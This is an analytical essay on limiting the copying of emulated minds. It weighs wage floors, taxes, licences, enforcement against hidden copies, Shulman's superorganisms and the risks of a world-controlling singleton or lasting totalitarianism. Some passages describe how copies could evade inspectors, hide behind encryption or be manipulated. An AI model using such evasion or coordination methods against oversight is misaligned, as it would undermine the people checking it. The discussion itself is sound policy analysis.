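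Bostrom and Shulman (2023) very tentatively put forward a list of claims in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*. They suggest that freedom of reproduction has to be adapted for minds with superhuman abilities to reproduce, much as campaign finance laws restrict how billionaires can use their freedom of speech. They think two beings can have the same moral status and still need different rules on reproduction if one of them is much easier to copy. They argue that any universal safety net eventually needs some limit on reproduction, but that with digital minds it needs one in the short run. They also point out that a firm or a state that creates minds for its own purposes may have none of a parent's sympathy for them, and they want regulation to prevent the creation of minds that wouldn't have adequately good lives.

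Bostrom and Shulman also doubt that consent is enough protection, which matters for Hanson's argument from the lawyer who agrees to be copied. They worry that one unusually compliant person could agree to be copied until the copies formed an enormous exploited underclass. Each copy could genuinely consent, but employers would have searched the whole population for the person who asks for least, so the consent would be poor evidence that most people would find such a life acceptable.

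### Who receives the gain

A government that decides to limit copying must also choose how, and the method matters at least as much as the number of copies allowed. The table applies several rules to the model, whose figures are again illustrations, not forecasts. The table assumes that humans own all the capital, still work for the going wage, and share any tax revenue equally among themselves. In the row for a hardware cap, humans own the computers in proportion to their other capital.

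| Rule | Population | Output | Left to each copy after upkeep and tax | Human with no capital | Owner of a hundredth | Average owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 10,000 | 20,000 | 0 | 1 | 101 | 10,001 |
| Complete ban | 1 | 200 | no copies | 100 | 101 | 200 |
| Wage floor of 10 | 100 | 2,000 | 9 | 10 | 20 | 1,010 |
| Tax of 9 per copy | 100 | 2,000 | 0 | 901 | 911 | 1,901 |
| Tax of 1 per copy | 2,500 | 10,000 | 0 | 2,501 | 2,551 | 7,501 |
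| Hardware for 99 copies per human | 100 | 2,000 | 0 | 10 | 29 | 1,901 |
| 30 percent free time | 7,000 | 14,000 | 0 | 1.4 | 71 | 7,001 |

A ban keeps human wages at 100, so people who own nothing are better off than they would be under unlimited copying. It also gives up nearly all of the possible growth. Hanson argued in 1994 that, without a world government or strong treaties, some country would develop emulations anyway, so a ban elsewhere would only delay them.

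### Wage floors

With a wage floor of 10, employers stop hiring when the population reaches 100, because one more worker would add less than 10 to output. Output is then 2,000, compared with 20,000 without a limit. This drop somewhat overstates the loss, since about half of the 20,000 goes on the upkeep of the extra copies. After upkeep, 10,001 is left without a limit and 1,901 with the floor. Under the floor, owners of capital lose 9,000 a year and workers, copied and human, gain 900.

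Small owners do especially badly, because the floor stops the transition at the point where they are worst off. Someone with a hundredth of the average share of capital gets 20, a fifth of what they would have with either unlimited copying or no copying.

A wage floor also limits hiring but doesn't directly limit copying. There are 99 jobs for copies per human, and together they pay 990. If copies took turns in these jobs, clans could afford to make more copies until there were about 990 per human, with nine out of ten idle at any moment. Clans would then spend the whole gain from higher wages on upkeep for idle copies.

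Even the copies with steady jobs might not keep the extra 9. A lender could refuse to finance a copy unless it agreed to repay 9 a year, or an employer could charge a copy 10 a year for hardware that costs 1. Hughes mentions that governments once outlawed company towns, where the employer was also landlord and shopkeeper. A wage floor would help copies only if similar laws covered loans and hardware rents.

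### Taxes and licences

A yearly tax of 9 per copy leads to the same population of 100, since a copy must earn 10 to cover its upkeep and the tax. But each copy keeps only 1, as it would without any limit, and the state collects 891 for every human, or roughly 900. Sharing the 900 equally raises the income of a human with no capital from 1 to 901.

In 1994, Hanson preferred taxes to bans. He expected total wealth to grow more slowly with a tax than without one, but faster than it would without emulations. In the model, every human in the table is better off with either tax than with a ban, which supports his preference. He noted in the same essay that, counted per copy, such a tax takes from the poor and gives to the relatively rich. He also thought it unwise to tax emulations especially heavily, because groups that a society sets apart are more likely to rebel.

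If the purpose is revenue, a tax of 9 is much too high. The state collects the most with a tax of 1, which brings in about 2,500 per human. The population is then 2,500 and the wage 2, the same levels that a single clan with a monopoly on copying would choose. Every human is better off than with the tax of 9, whatever they own, and there are about 25 times as many copies, each with the same income after tax. Anyone who owns less than half the average share of capital is also better off than with no tax. A tax of 9 makes sense only for a government that wants fewer copies for some other reason, such as fear that they will outvote humans.

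The state could get the same result as the tax of 9 by auctioning 99 yearly licences per human, each allowing one copy to run. Bidders would pay up to 9, because a copy earns 10 and costs 1. If the state gives the licences away instead, the 9 goes to whoever receives them. A copy that owns its licence keeps the 9, while a copy that rents one from its clan or employer is no better off than without a limit.

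Taxes and quotas lead to different results once the economy grows. If capital increases tenfold, a tax of 9 lets the population rise from 100 to 1,000 and leaves the wage at 10. Under a fixed quota of 100, the wage rises to about 32 and a licence becomes worth about 31, so the reward for running a copy without a licence more than triples. In an economy that grows as fast as Hanson expects, a government would have to keep issuing licences or face stronger evasion every month.

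Licences also affect which copies survive. Shulman and Bostrom warn that economic pressure could lead owners to erase "obsolete" minds and run newer ones on the same hardware. Transferable licences would add to this pressure. A copy that earns 9.5 could easily pay its own upkeep, but whoever holds its licence would make more by replacing it with one that earns 10. Tying each licence to a particular copy for as long as that copy wants to live would prevent this.

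A limit on the total number of emulations doesn't stop employers from favouring a few profitable minds, either. Hanson thought preventing that would require a separate limit on copies of each emulation. Giving each person an allowance of 99 copies that they couldn't sell would achieve this. But many people would leave their allowance unused, and employers would have to use less suitable workers.

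### Counting heads and counting computers

A limit on the number of copies is easy to get around if copies can run faster. Since a copy's cost rises only in proportion to its speed, 99 licensed copies running at about a hundred times human speed could do the work of nearly 10,000 at human speed, and the pay for a human year of work would fall back to about 1. To prevent this, taxes and licences would have to be set per year that a copy experiences, and a wage floor per hour that it experiences.

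A cap on hardware avoids this problem because it limits the total amount of thinking. If computing power is scarce, the yearly rent for enough to run one copy rises from 1 to 10, and the owners of the computers receive the difference. In the table, people who own nothing get no more than they would with a wage floor. A hardware cap also restricts all other uses of computers, and programmers can weaken it by fitting more minds onto the same machines. It doesn't limit the number of copies either, because the hardware that runs 100 copies at normal speed could run 10,000 at a hundredth of that speed. The 10,000 would do no more work in total than the 100, but they would have a hundred times as many votes if every copy had a vote.

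### Endowments

The bond that Shulman and Bostrom suggest could be a weak limit or a very strong one, depending on who keeps the money. At 5 percent interest, an endowment of 20 times a copy's yearly upkeep would pay for that upkeep indefinitely. If investors only have to deposit this sum, and keep the interest while the copy supports itself, copying costs them very little extra. The bond then protects copies from destitution but does little to reduce their number.

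If instead the maker has to give the 20 to the copy and may not recover it from the copy's wages, nobody will make copies for profit. The number of copies then depends on how many people would spend that much to have another version of themselves, much as people spend money on children. Each copy would start life with a secure income, which none of the other rules provides. Brin considered a similar outcome as a thought experiment. He thought a tax on rapid reproduction might encourage emulations to invest heavily in a few offspring instead of producing a great many, but he stressed that it was too early to prescribe anything. The obvious way to cheat is for the copy to promise privately to pay the gift back. A rich person could also afford far more copies than a poor one.

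An endowment would still work if AI took over nearly all paid work. A wage floor would not help copies that nobody wants to hire, and a tax would fall on whoever supports them out of kindness.

### Hughes's labour laws

Hughes also proposed laws to limit how much of a copy's life employers can use. Nobody could work more than 50 hours a week, even if everyone could take drugs to stay awake. Emulations would have to keep at least 30 percent of their processing time for their own unpaid enrichment, and employers could not use drugs or chips to make workers loyal.

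The 30 percent rule has a surprisingly small downside in the model. A copy that works 70 percent of the time still has to earn 1, so employers pay about 1.43 for a full year of work. The population settles at 7,000 and output at 14,000. The copies gain free time but no extra money. The rule prevents 3,000 copies per human, compared with 9,900 for a wage floor of 10. The downside would be smaller still if rest makes copies more productive, although Hanson expects competition to give them that much rest anyway.

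The 50-hour week would halve both the population and output if copies would otherwise work 100 hours, but it would have no effect if they would otherwise work 50. Inspectors would have to count hours as the copy experiences them, since a copy running at a thousand times human speed works 50 hours in three minutes of ordinary time.

Hanson's example of a plumber, nearly all of whose copies end after a two-hour job, shows how an employer might evade both rules. No copy works close to 50 hours, and the employer could claim that each copy's free time was due later in the day. A law on hours therefore needs to cover the whole clan or restrict ending copies after a shift. With that addition, the law would improve copies' lives more than a wage floor would, for each copy it prevents from being made.

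### China's birth limits as a yardstick

Hanson wrote in 2006 that escaping low wages would take population controls "far more Draconian than those in China today". *Assessing the impact of the "one-child policy" in China* (Gietel-Basten, Han and Cheng, 2019) describes how China limited births before the one-child rule, through a programme known as "later, longer, fewer" that formally began in 1973. It set minimum ages for marriage, required gaps between births, and allowed couples two children in cities and three in the countryside. The one-child limit followed in 1979, and the government began to add exemptions in 1984, for instance for some rural couples whose first child was a girl. It ended all one-child restrictions in 2015.

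Demographers' estimates of how much these limits reduced China's population differ by hundreds of millions. Gietel-Basten and colleagues compared China with a "synthetic China", a weighted average of countries whose birth rates and other characteristics had resembled China's before each policy began. They estimated that the 1973 programme had reduced the population by about 85 million by the end of the decade, but found no statistically significant effect from the stricter 1979 rule. Goodkind (2019), in *Formal comment on “Assessing the impact of the ‘one-child policy’ in China”*, replied that without birth restrictions the population would be more than half a billion larger, and a billion larger by 2060.

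They were partly answering different questions. For the years after 1979, Gietel-Basten and colleagues measured only what the one-child rule added to the limits already in force, whereas Goodkind's half billion is for the whole programme. Goodkind also objects that South Korea makes up three quarters of the synthetic China for that period, although its economy was growing exceptionally fast. South Korea had a comprehensive family planning programme too. But Goodkind's case that the one-child phase mattered also has a weakness, because it depends on births otherwise rebounding from 2.8 to 4 per woman, a larger rebound than almost any country has experienced. The programme as a whole probably prevented a great many births, but it is much less clear how much its harshest phase added.

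That phase did terrible harm. Goodkind reports that nearly one in four Chinese women was sterilised in the early 1980s. Gietel-Basten and colleagues list forced abortions, a skewed ratio of boys to girls, and parents who lost their only child and could not have another. If parents exceeded their quota, officials could cut their wages by 10 to 20 percent for up to 14 years. *Illegal births and legal abortions*, a review of the policy, adds that local differences in the rules and fines created inequity.

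Hanson's comparison with China, if anything, understates the scale of the limits needed. If Goodkind's estimate of half a billion is right, China's limits left its population about a quarter smaller than it would have been, while a wage of 10 in the model requires a population 99 percent smaller.

A limit on copying would also go against what people want more than China's birth limits did. Basten and Jiang (2015), in *Fertility in China*, doubted that many people wanted more children than the restrictions allowed, and later events support them. According to *Only Children and Low Family Size Ideals*, neither relaxing the limits nor paying parents has raised births significantly. *Effect evaluation, prediction and response strategy analysis of China’s birth policy adjustment* puts China's fertility at only 1.1 births per woman in 2022. China's government was therefore largely pushing people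 to have fewer children when they were already moving that way. A government that limited copies to 100 would be stopping investors from making a profit of 9 a year on an extra copy that costs 1, and investors would keep wanting that profit.

Some of the Chinese experience does apply to copying. Goodkind cites findings that parents in areas with double the usual fines had 0.3 to 0.4 fewer births, which suggests that people respond to the price of having children as well as to prohibitions. Limits on copying would be harder to enforce, because a copy is far easier to hide than a pregnancy, and even in China enforcement depended on circumstances the government did not fully control. Officials could easily monitor pregnancies on collective farms but lost much of that ability when China broke the farms up.

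Limiting copying wouldn't require the physical coercion, because a government can refuse somebody hardware without touching anyone's body. But it would still have to decide what to do with illegal copies. In China much of the penalty fell on the child. *Navigating identity* describes how families who couldn't pay the fine were denied a *hukou*, the household registration that gives access to public schools and health care. An illegal copy would be just as innocent as those children, and deleting it would mean killing a person with an adult's memories and plans. But if the government let it live and work, its maker would get what they wanted. Fining the maker more than the copy could ever earn would avoid punishing the copy, if the government could find the maker and the maker could pay.

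## Enforcing a limit: hidden copies, free zones and world government

Fining people who make illegal copies works only if the government can catch them, and cheating could be very profitable. In his exchange with Hughes, Hanson imagined an emulation named John Smith who wants to start a business with 10,000 employees. The hardware for one copy costs $1 a year, but regulation has pushed the legal wage up to $100. A lawful workforce would cost John $1,000,000 a year. If he secretly made 10,000 copies of himself instead, he would pay $10,000 a year for hardware, plus the cost of hiding the computers.

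### How large a fine would have to be

Leaving aside the cost of hiding, cheating saves John 990,000 dollars a year. Suppose inspectors have a 1 percent chance of catching him each year, and he cares only about the average result. A fine deters him only if 1 percent of it is more than 990,000 dollars, so it must exceed 99 million dollars. A fine of about that size only takes back what he saved, because at those odds a cheat goes about 100 years on average before being caught.

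The same calculation works for any wage. To deter cheating, the fine per hidden copy must exceed the yearly saving divided by the yearly chance of detection. The table gives the smallest fine that would deter when a copy costs 1 a year to run, with John's case in the bottom row. The figures are illustrative.

| Legal wage | 1% chance of detection | 10% chance | 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 10 | 2 |
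| 10 | 900 | 90 | 18 |
| 100 | 9,900 | 990 | 198 |

The same rule applies to taxes, since hiding a copy saves the tax owed on it. A tax of 1, which raises the most revenue in the model, is therefore also much easier to enforce than a tax of 9.

John probably couldn't pay 99 million dollars, and a fine larger than he can pay deters him no more than the largest fine he can pay. Holding his clan liable would partly solve this problem. In the *Introduction* to *The Age of Em*, Hanson himself expects clans to be legally liable for what their members do, and to regulate their members to protect the clan's reputation. A clan of ten million could pay John's fine at about 10 dollars each, so it would have a good reason to watch him, though less if it shared his profits.

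Rapid growth makes deterrence harder. If John's investments doubled every month, as Hanson expects the whole economy to do, the 82,500 dollars he saved by cheating in his first month would grow to about 169 million by the end of the year. He could then pay the fine from that month's savings alone. The government would have to catch him within weeks or set fines as a share of his wealth.

### Why the copies would keep quiet

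Labour inspectors today can hope that an underpaid worker will complain, but Hanson presumes that John's copies won't. Each copy remembers deciding on the plan, and one that goes to the police may be switched off.

A government could remove that fear by promising a legal life and a reward to any copy that informs. Few copies would need to accept. If each copy independently had a one-in-a-million chance of informing in a given year, 10,000 copies would give about the 1 percent chance of detection assumed above. If each had a one-in-ten-thousand chance, the chance of detection would be 63 percent.

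But John's copies all started as the same man, so an offer that tempts one probably tempts most of them, and John can find out beforehand by trying the offer on one copy. He can also replace his workers every week with the saved version that agreed to the plan. Rewards for informers would work better against somebody who copies other people, or who leaves the copies running long enough for them to change their minds.

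### Which computers inspectors would have to check

If nobody complains, inspectors have to search for the copies. Hanson thought they might need to check every computer that could run an emulation anywhere near as efficiently as purpose-built machines.

The range of computers that inspectors must check depends on the legal wage. If the wage is ten times the cost of running a copy on the best computers, hiding a copy is profitable on any computer less than ten times as expensive to use as the best ones, so inspectors can ignore the rest. If the wage is a hundred times that cost, they have to check computers up to a hundred times as expensive. A higher wage therefore makes cheating more tempting and gives cheats more computers on which to hide copies.

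Hanson's alternative was to estimate how many people each product or service requires, and then look for firms that declare too few workers. This is much less promising now than it was in 2006, because a firm with a tiny staff and a large output may be using AI rather than hidden copies.

Prisco suggested in his comment on the debate that something like digital rights management, the software locks that publishers put on films and music, might help protect emulations from slavery, but he expected crackers to get round it. A lock would be even less useful against John, who owns the file, knows its contents and wants to run it.

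The first emulations would be very hard to hide. Each would need an estimated 10,000 or more high-end chips, so John's workforce would need at least 100 million. Hiding copies would become practical only once each needed far fewer chips, so governments would have some time to build an inspection system.

### Where the ten-times ceiling comes from

Eugen Leitl, another participant in the mailing-list discussion, thought nobody would be able to regulate emulations that didn't want regulation. Hanson thought regulation could raise wages, but to no more than ten times the unregulated level, because going further would require draconian monitoring. If copies would earn 1 dollar a year without regulation, regulation might get them 10, which is still tiny by today's standards.

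The fine needed to deter hidden copies rises steadily with the gap between the legal wage and the cost of a copy, and better detection can offset a wider gap. Hanson's ceiling of ten is therefore a guess about how good inspection can get, since nothing in the calculation singles out that number.

The model suggests, however, that even a wage floor of 10 would need very thorough inspection. Under that floor, employers hire until there are 100 copies per human, and hidden copies count towards that total because they do real work. About 100 hidden copies per human, only 1 percent of the number of copies that would exist without a limit, would therefore leave no lawful jobs. With a wage floor of 2, it would take about 2,500 hidden copies per human, or 25 percent. The number of hidden copies needed to eliminate lawful jobs falls with the square of the wage floor, so doubling the floor cuts that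 number to a quarter.

Honest employers also have to compete with the cheats, and a firm that pays 100 for work that John gets for 1 will lose its customers to him. *Rules*, the chapter on law in *The Age of Em*, makes the general point that in a more competitive world weak enforcement selects for cheating as well as for honest success. Hanson concludes that emulations would be even more eager for laws that work. This seems right for laws against theft, which nearly everyone wants enforced, but it's less clear for a limit on copying, because the clans that do best without the limit would want it to fail.

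### Cheap detection and the public's choice

Hughes replied that people evade laws everywhere. Employers pay cash to get round the minimum wage, and some countries still have slavery, but the usual response is to improve the state's enforcement rather than give up on labour law. He thought a democratic state can go only as far as the public will pay for enforcement and tolerate intrusion on liberty and privacy.

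Hughes expected technology to remove much of the first limit. He broke the speed limit on his way to work every day and had received two tickets in ten years. Catching most speeding drivers would take about ten times as many traffic police, which nobody can afford, but a tracker in every car could do it cheaply. Voters would then have to decide whether they wanted people to obey the speed limit. They might raise it to the 80 miles an hour that people already drove, or keep it and collect the fines. He wanted a similar public debate about surveillance of emulations. He also granted that democracies can destroy liberties and waste vast sums on law enforcement, citing the American response to terrorism.

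The table supports Hughes on the value of detection. If the yearly chance of catching John rises from 1 to 50 percent, the necessary fine falls from 99 million dollars to just under 2 million. But John's copies are harder to detect than cars on a public road, because they are inside a private building and look like any other computing from outside.

Bostrom and Shulman think society will need to monitor privately owned computers anyway. Somebody could imprison, torture or murder a digital mind inside a computer without anyone knowing, and ordinary laws on wages and safety would have to apply inside computers if most people lived and worked there. To protect privacy, they suggest a digital inspector that gets full access to a machine, reports only whether it found a crime, and then erases its memory of everything else. Its source code could be public so everyone could check how it worked.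 In *The Age of Em*, Hanson describes police copies that would do much the same.

This idea addresses much of the objection that enforcement would destroy privacy. It also reduces the extra work of enforcing a limit on copying, because a society that already inspects computers for kidnapped minds can count the minds at the same time. It doesn't help inspectors find undeclared computers. Bostrom and Shulman also warn that cryptography could make some things easier to hide. If John ran his copies under encryption that an inspector couldn't break, the inspector would know only that the machine was busy. The government might then have to ban any large computation that inspectors can't read, and voters might find that much harder to accept than an inspector who forgets.

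### Free wage zones

Even perfect inspection at home would not enforce a limit if copies could work abroad. Hanson pointed out that a wage floor would require global governance to prevent "free wage zones", and Hughes agreed.

In the model, even a small zone of this kind would matter. Suppose a country with 1 percent of the world's people and capital has no limit on copying, while everyone else has a wage floor of 10. That country would have about as many minds as the rest of the world and would produce about 9 percent of world output. Capital would earn ten times as much there as elsewhere, so investors would try to move their factories and patents in. Other countries could refuse to buy from the zone, but much of what it sold would be legal advice, designs and software sent over a data link. To enforce such a refusal, customs officers would have to work out who had written a contract, which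 is the same problem as in John's case.

Hughes and Hanson agreed that global governance would be needed, but Hughes took this as a reason to build it, while Hanson took it as one more reason to expect low wages. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson accepts that strong global coordination could limit copying, but says the surveillance it needs is "hard to manage". In a passage that Caplan quotes on Econlib, Hanson is more open about the book's approach, writing that he assumes social systems will mostly fail to prevent outcomes like these. That assumption is reasonable for a baseline, but it is not evidence that limits would fail.

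### Shulman's superorganisms

Hughes and Hanson both assumed that governing the world would be difficult. Shulman (2010) argued that copying might make it much easier in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, a paper about groups of copies willing to die for a shared aim, which he called superorganisms. The Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with the dangers of powerful AI, published the paper.

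Shulman first argues that such groups would be more productive than copies who each want to go on living. People work far better when rested and interested than when tired or bored. A superorganism could save one member's state at its best and start a copy from it whenever a short job came up. After the job, the group would delete the copy and run a fresh one on the same hardware. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold for jobs that take less than about an hour. For a longer job, a copy could first learn the background, and the group could then save that copy's state and start a new copy from it for each part of the work.

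He expects even larger gains from experiments. The group could teach a million copies by different methods, test them all, keep the best as the template for the next generation and delete the rest. It could do the same with changes to the software that imitate drugs or brain surgery. Most of these would damage the mind, but a few might improve it. Some improvements would work only for the mind the group had tested them on, so rivals couldn't use them and the group's lead would grow.

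Copies that wanted to survive would resist all of this, but Shulman thinks enough people would accept it. He cites a 2009 survey of philosophers on whether a person survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third thought, or leaned towards thinking, that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought the person dies. Someone with the first view might regard being deleted and replaced by a copy made the night before as no worse than forgetting an evening. Others might think deletion is death and still accept it for a cause, as a soldier does. Even a woman who cared only about her own future selves would have a reason to make them care about each other if she expected to become two copies and cared equally about both.

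The survey is weak evidence, as Shulman partly acknowledges. Its question was about one person with one successor, and a philosopher's answer to a questionnaire is a poor guide to what a copy would do at the end of its shift. But the argument doesn't depend on many volunteers, because a few people with the right views could found a superorganism, just as copies of one willing lawyer can fill a labour market.

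When wages only just cover hardware, competitors with even a small advantage can price everyone else out. If short-lived copies did twice as much work on the same hardware, the pay for a year of human work in the model would fall to 0.5, while a copy that wanted to live would still cost 1 to run.

A government could outlaw the practice, but Shulman expects competition between states to undermine the law. If economies double every few weeks, a state that allows superorganisms could soon be rich enough to disarm the others, or the others might drop their own bans to keep up. Such a state might also be more willing to fight. In Shulman's example, a surprise attack would destroy the enemy, but retaliation would kill 90 percent of the attacker's population. That prospect would horrify people who care about their own survival, but a superorganism could treat the losses as ordinary deletions and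 replace its members on new hardware. Shulman concludes that superorganisms would become dominant unless a singleton could control the competition.

### Police restored from a saved state

Superorganisms might also provide the means to build that singleton. A government could test one emulation exhaustively, putting copies of it through staged temptations and inspecting its software for signs of disloyalty. Once satisfied, it could fill its police force, army and civil service with copies from that one saved state. A fresh copy would replace each officer after a short period of work, before experience could change its loyalties. Shulman imagines as many as one officer for every other resident.

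A police officer for every resident would be impossibly expensive with human police, but might be affordable in a society of emulated minds. With a population of 100 and a wage floor of 10, the officers' hardware would cost about 100 a year, or about 5 percent of what the model's economy has left after upkeep. The government would have to exempt its police from the limit on copies.

States that distrust each other could use the same technique to enforce a treaty. Shulman describes two governments, each staffed by its own superorganism, that agree to limit a dangerous technology. Joint inspection teams contain copies from both sides. They work inside a program that has publicly readable code and protects them from tampering. All members see the same information, and each can independently alert the world to a violation. Their messages are public and too short to contain a hidden code. The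 teams also return regularly to their saved states, so they can't carry military secrets home. A state could therefore let its rivals search everywhere without revealing anything except violations. If enough states joined, the arrangement could grow into a singleton.

Shulman says these methods would work for almost any purpose. The same police could enforce limits on copying, ban weapons of mass destruction, protect a liberal democratic constitution, or maintain what he calls "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism". He hopes that people will choose the first emulations carefully, test them and encourage benevolence in them, so that whatever the emulations build keeps something of human values.

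### Hanson's reply

Hanson answered in 2011 with *Shulman On Superorgs*, on his blog Overcoming Bias. He said that the Singularity Institute expected a single powerful mind to rule the world, and suspected that this had distracted Shulman from thinking about how emulations would live. His main objections are that sharing values has drawbacks and might achieve little.

Hanson starts from the record of evolution and human organisations. The parts of one brain share values closely, the members of a team or firm less so, and the members of a species or nation far less. If sharing values were easy and useful at every scale, we would expect to see more of it in the largest groups. Hanson suggests that a mind's values may be mixed up with everything else it has learned, rather than stored in a small file that engineers can copy from one mind to another. Values would then drift as different copies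 adapted to different work, and finding and correcting the drift could take a lot of work. Humans have also evolved over a very long time to be loyal to their teams, and he suspects that pushing loyalty further would weaken something else, such as mental agility.

Another drawback of brief copies is that what they learn is lost when they end. It may be impossible to merge thousands of copies, each changed by a different job, back into one mind. A group that keeps a single version must then use the copy that is best on average, which may be worse at every particular job than a specialist. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson estimates that copies made for a day or less cut costs by a factor of two or three but give up the chance to learn from their tasks. He expects them to do most of the work anyway.

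Hanson thinks property, contracts and trade could achieve most of Shulman's gains without special devotion. A copy could agree before its creation to start with certain resources and end when it can no longer earn enough to support itself. Emulations would need property rights anyway to protect them from theft and enslavement by other clans, and applying the same rights within a clan would cost little more. Hanson grants that copies trained for the same job could share values more easily and so coordinate a little better. He concludes that this would at most make organisations somewhat larger, and that it gives no reason to expect a single organisation covering the whole world.

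### Which steps hold up

Shulman and Hanson agree about more than the tone of the reply suggests. Both expect short-lived copies to do much of the work because they are cheaper, but they disagree about why a copy would be willing to end. Hanson thinks it might see ending as like forgetting an afternoon, or might be honouring a contract, and neither reason would make it die for its clan in a war. Shulman has made a good case that competition favours copies who are willing to end, but he hasn't shown that it favours copies who share one set of aims.

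Hanson's point about lost learning applies most strongly to a group with only one version of its members. Shulman allows for saving new states after training, so a superorganism could keep separate templates for lawyers, plumbers and programmers. But each new template has had different experiences, so somebody must test its loyalty again. The more a group specialises, the closer it comes to needing the burdensome checking that Hanson describes.

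A police force needs much less agreement than an economy does. A commenter on Overcoming Bias observed that members of a superorganism need only put the orders of a particular hierarchy above their own lives, not share all their values. Officers who agree about enforcing one law could disagree about everything else. It would be hard to rule out such a force using Hanson's argument about the drawbacks of shared values.

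Unchanging officers would also struggle to keep up with people who change their methods. A force restored every morning to the same state can't learn John's newest way of hiding computers unless its commanders retrain it, and each retraining might shift its loyalties. Identical officers have the same blind spots, too. Bostrom and Shulman note that an attacker with an exact copy of a mind could experiment on it until they found a manipulation that worked, then use it on the entire clan. A thief who stole the police template could test a lie on copies a million times before telling it to a real officer.

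Hanson doesn't discuss the joint inspection teams in his reply, although they are Shulman's main route to world government. The teams don't require the two sides to share any values, so evidence that nations don't share values is a weak objection to them. The more serious difficulty is that both sides must be able to trust the machinery. Bostrom and Shulman consider a similar device, an artificial mind that two rivals build together to enforce a treaty. They point out that it fails if one side can plant a hidden flaw that the other can't detect. The less skilled side could design the mind and let the more skilled side inspect it, but only if the less skilled side can build one good enough for the job. They also think AI would help more with enforcing agreements than with reaching them.

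Shulman's other route, in which one state outgrows and disarms the rest, depends on very rapid growth. If copies in one state do twice as much work on the same hardware, its output in the model ends up at 40,000 instead of 20,000. The American economy was much larger than the Soviet one throughout the Cold War, yet the United States couldn't disarm the Soviet Union. If economies doubled every few weeks, a small head start might become overwhelming, but there is little evidence for such growth. The difference between superorganisms and everyone else is also smaller than the surprise attack example suggests, because emulations who want to live could keep backups in a safe place and might survive the retaliation too.

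Hanson is therefore right that Shulman hasn't shown that superorganisms would produce a world government. But Hanson's own evidence comes from creatures that nobody could copy, test or restore. In *The Age of Em* he accepts that strong central rulers become more feasible when leaders can run faster than their subjects and put short-lived copies of themselves in positions of trust. Better coordination could also work against a world government. Bostrom and Shulman warn that it might help cartels and criminal groups resist regulation, and that a group spread over several countries could survive action by any one of them. Threatening to punish the group's members would achieve little if they were willing to die for it, so courts would have to target its aims or its creators.

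### One authority over the whole world

States could limit copying by treaty without forming a singleton. They could agree to inspect each other's computers and keep their own taxes, armies and laws. But if a state left the treaty, the remaining members would have to stop it early, by force if necessary. In the model, a country without limits has ten times the output of an equally large one with a wage floor of 10, and more than five times as much left after upkeep to spend on weapons or anything else. An authority that could reliably stop any state that left would be close to a singleton.

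Bostrom thought in 2005 that a singleton was more likely than not to form eventually. He pointed to the growth of political units from bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nations and international organisations. He expected surveillance and reliable lie detection to help, though he noted that cryptography might hinder it. The trend is some evidence for his view, but none of those units has had to govern everyone, and each had rivals.

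Rival states help keep governments tolerable. Bostrom observes that when a single state goes bad, its people can emigrate, other states can overtake or invade it, and successful societies elsewhere give reformers a model. None of this would happen under a bad singleton. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* also points out that nobody could "vote with their feet" against a world government. Emulations would lose more than humans from being unable to leave, because they could otherwise emigrate over a data link. The free wage zone that undermines a limit on copying might also be the only refuge for a copy fleeing an abusive owner or a tyrant.

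Caplan, whose work on totalitarianism Shulman cites, worried about this remedy. On Econlib (2008), he gave a 5 percent chance that a world totalitarian government would emerge in the next thousand years and last at least another thousand. He thought that people who turned to world government to prevent catastrophes might be preparing the way for a worse one. In an earlier Econlib post (2005), he argued that succession is the weak point of totalitarian states. They have to find new leaders who still believe in the system, and while freer countries exist, they must expose those leaders to demoralising outside influences or fall behind. He therefore feared any technology that would solve the succession problem, and any movement towards world government.

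A world government run by copies could avoid the need for a successor by restoring the same ruler from a saved state. There would also be no freer country left to influence anyone. Caplan's 5 percent is a guess about the future in general, and the probability should be higher for a world that has already built a global authority staffed by copies.

*Stable totalitarianism*, an overview on the Effective Altruism Forum, ranks the danger somewhat below the most pressing problems because a regime would have to take several unlikely steps. It would first have to dominate much of the world, by conquest or by taking over a great power or a world government, and then entrench itself. This is reassuring about the present world, but the first step would be much easier for an agency with the right to inspect every computer on Earth.

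It is uncertain how long such a regime could last. Holden Karnofsky has argued that digital people could make societies stable for billions of years, but in Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"* he called his discussion of this "pretty hand-wavy" and acknowledged that no detailed technical report supported it. The regime could fall because hardware fails, attackers find flaws, or a government of identical minds makes the same mistake everywhere at once. But higher wages would not justify even a tyranny that lasted only a few centuries.

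Hughes wanted the authority to be accountable. When another debater suggested that a friendly AI could keep humans and emulations in separate protected regions, Hughes replied that an AI with that much power would be a benevolent monarch unless people could control and replace it. He thought it would be acceptable only as part of a democratic world government. In his closing remarks, he admitted that most people wouldn't want to live under a despot or a super-AI, and wouldn't trust a shared moral code to stop defectors.

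Police whose loyalties never change are hard to hold accountable. If officers were loyal to the American constitution of 1789, and restored to that loyalty every morning, they would still be returning escaped slaves to their owners. Officers who obey the current government could adapt, but they would also obey a government that had just cancelled elections. Bostrom and Shulman want several parts of society to jointly supervise and control any automated security force, and they advise against making many permanent choices early. Shulman's joint teams could provide this shared control within a country as well as between countries. If rival parties each supplied some of the officers, and every officer could raise the alarm, no single party could secretly change the police's loyalties.

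## Sharing the wealth: who counts as poor and who pays

Even a government that nobody could evade would have to decide who should support whom. In his published exchange with Hughes, Hanson divided people into eight classes by whether they were human or emulated, rich or poor, and much or little copied, and repeatedly asked which classes Hughes wanted to help. A rich woman with no copies belongs to one class, a penniless man with a million copies to another, and each of his copies to a third. It isn't obvious whether the woman owes the man money or his clan owes her some.

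### Counting the poor

Which group is poorest depends on what one counts. The table shows four people at the end of the unregulated case, when the wage and a copy's upkeep are both 1 a year and a human's food and shelter cost 10. As before, the figures are illustrations, not forecasts.

| Person | Income per head | Income as a multiple of living costs | Income of the whole clan |
|---|---|---|---|
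| Human with no capital and no copies | 1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Human with a thousandth of the average capital and no copies | 11 | 1.1 | 11 |
| Member of a clan of 1,000 copies | 1 | 1 | 1,000 |
| Member of a clan of a million copies | 1 | 1 | 1,000,000 |

Copies have the lowest income per head, along with humans who own nothing. A human with a thousandth of the average capital has eleven times a copy's income but spends nearly all of it on food and shelter. Relative to living costs, that human is about as poor as a copy, and a human with no capital is far worse off than either.

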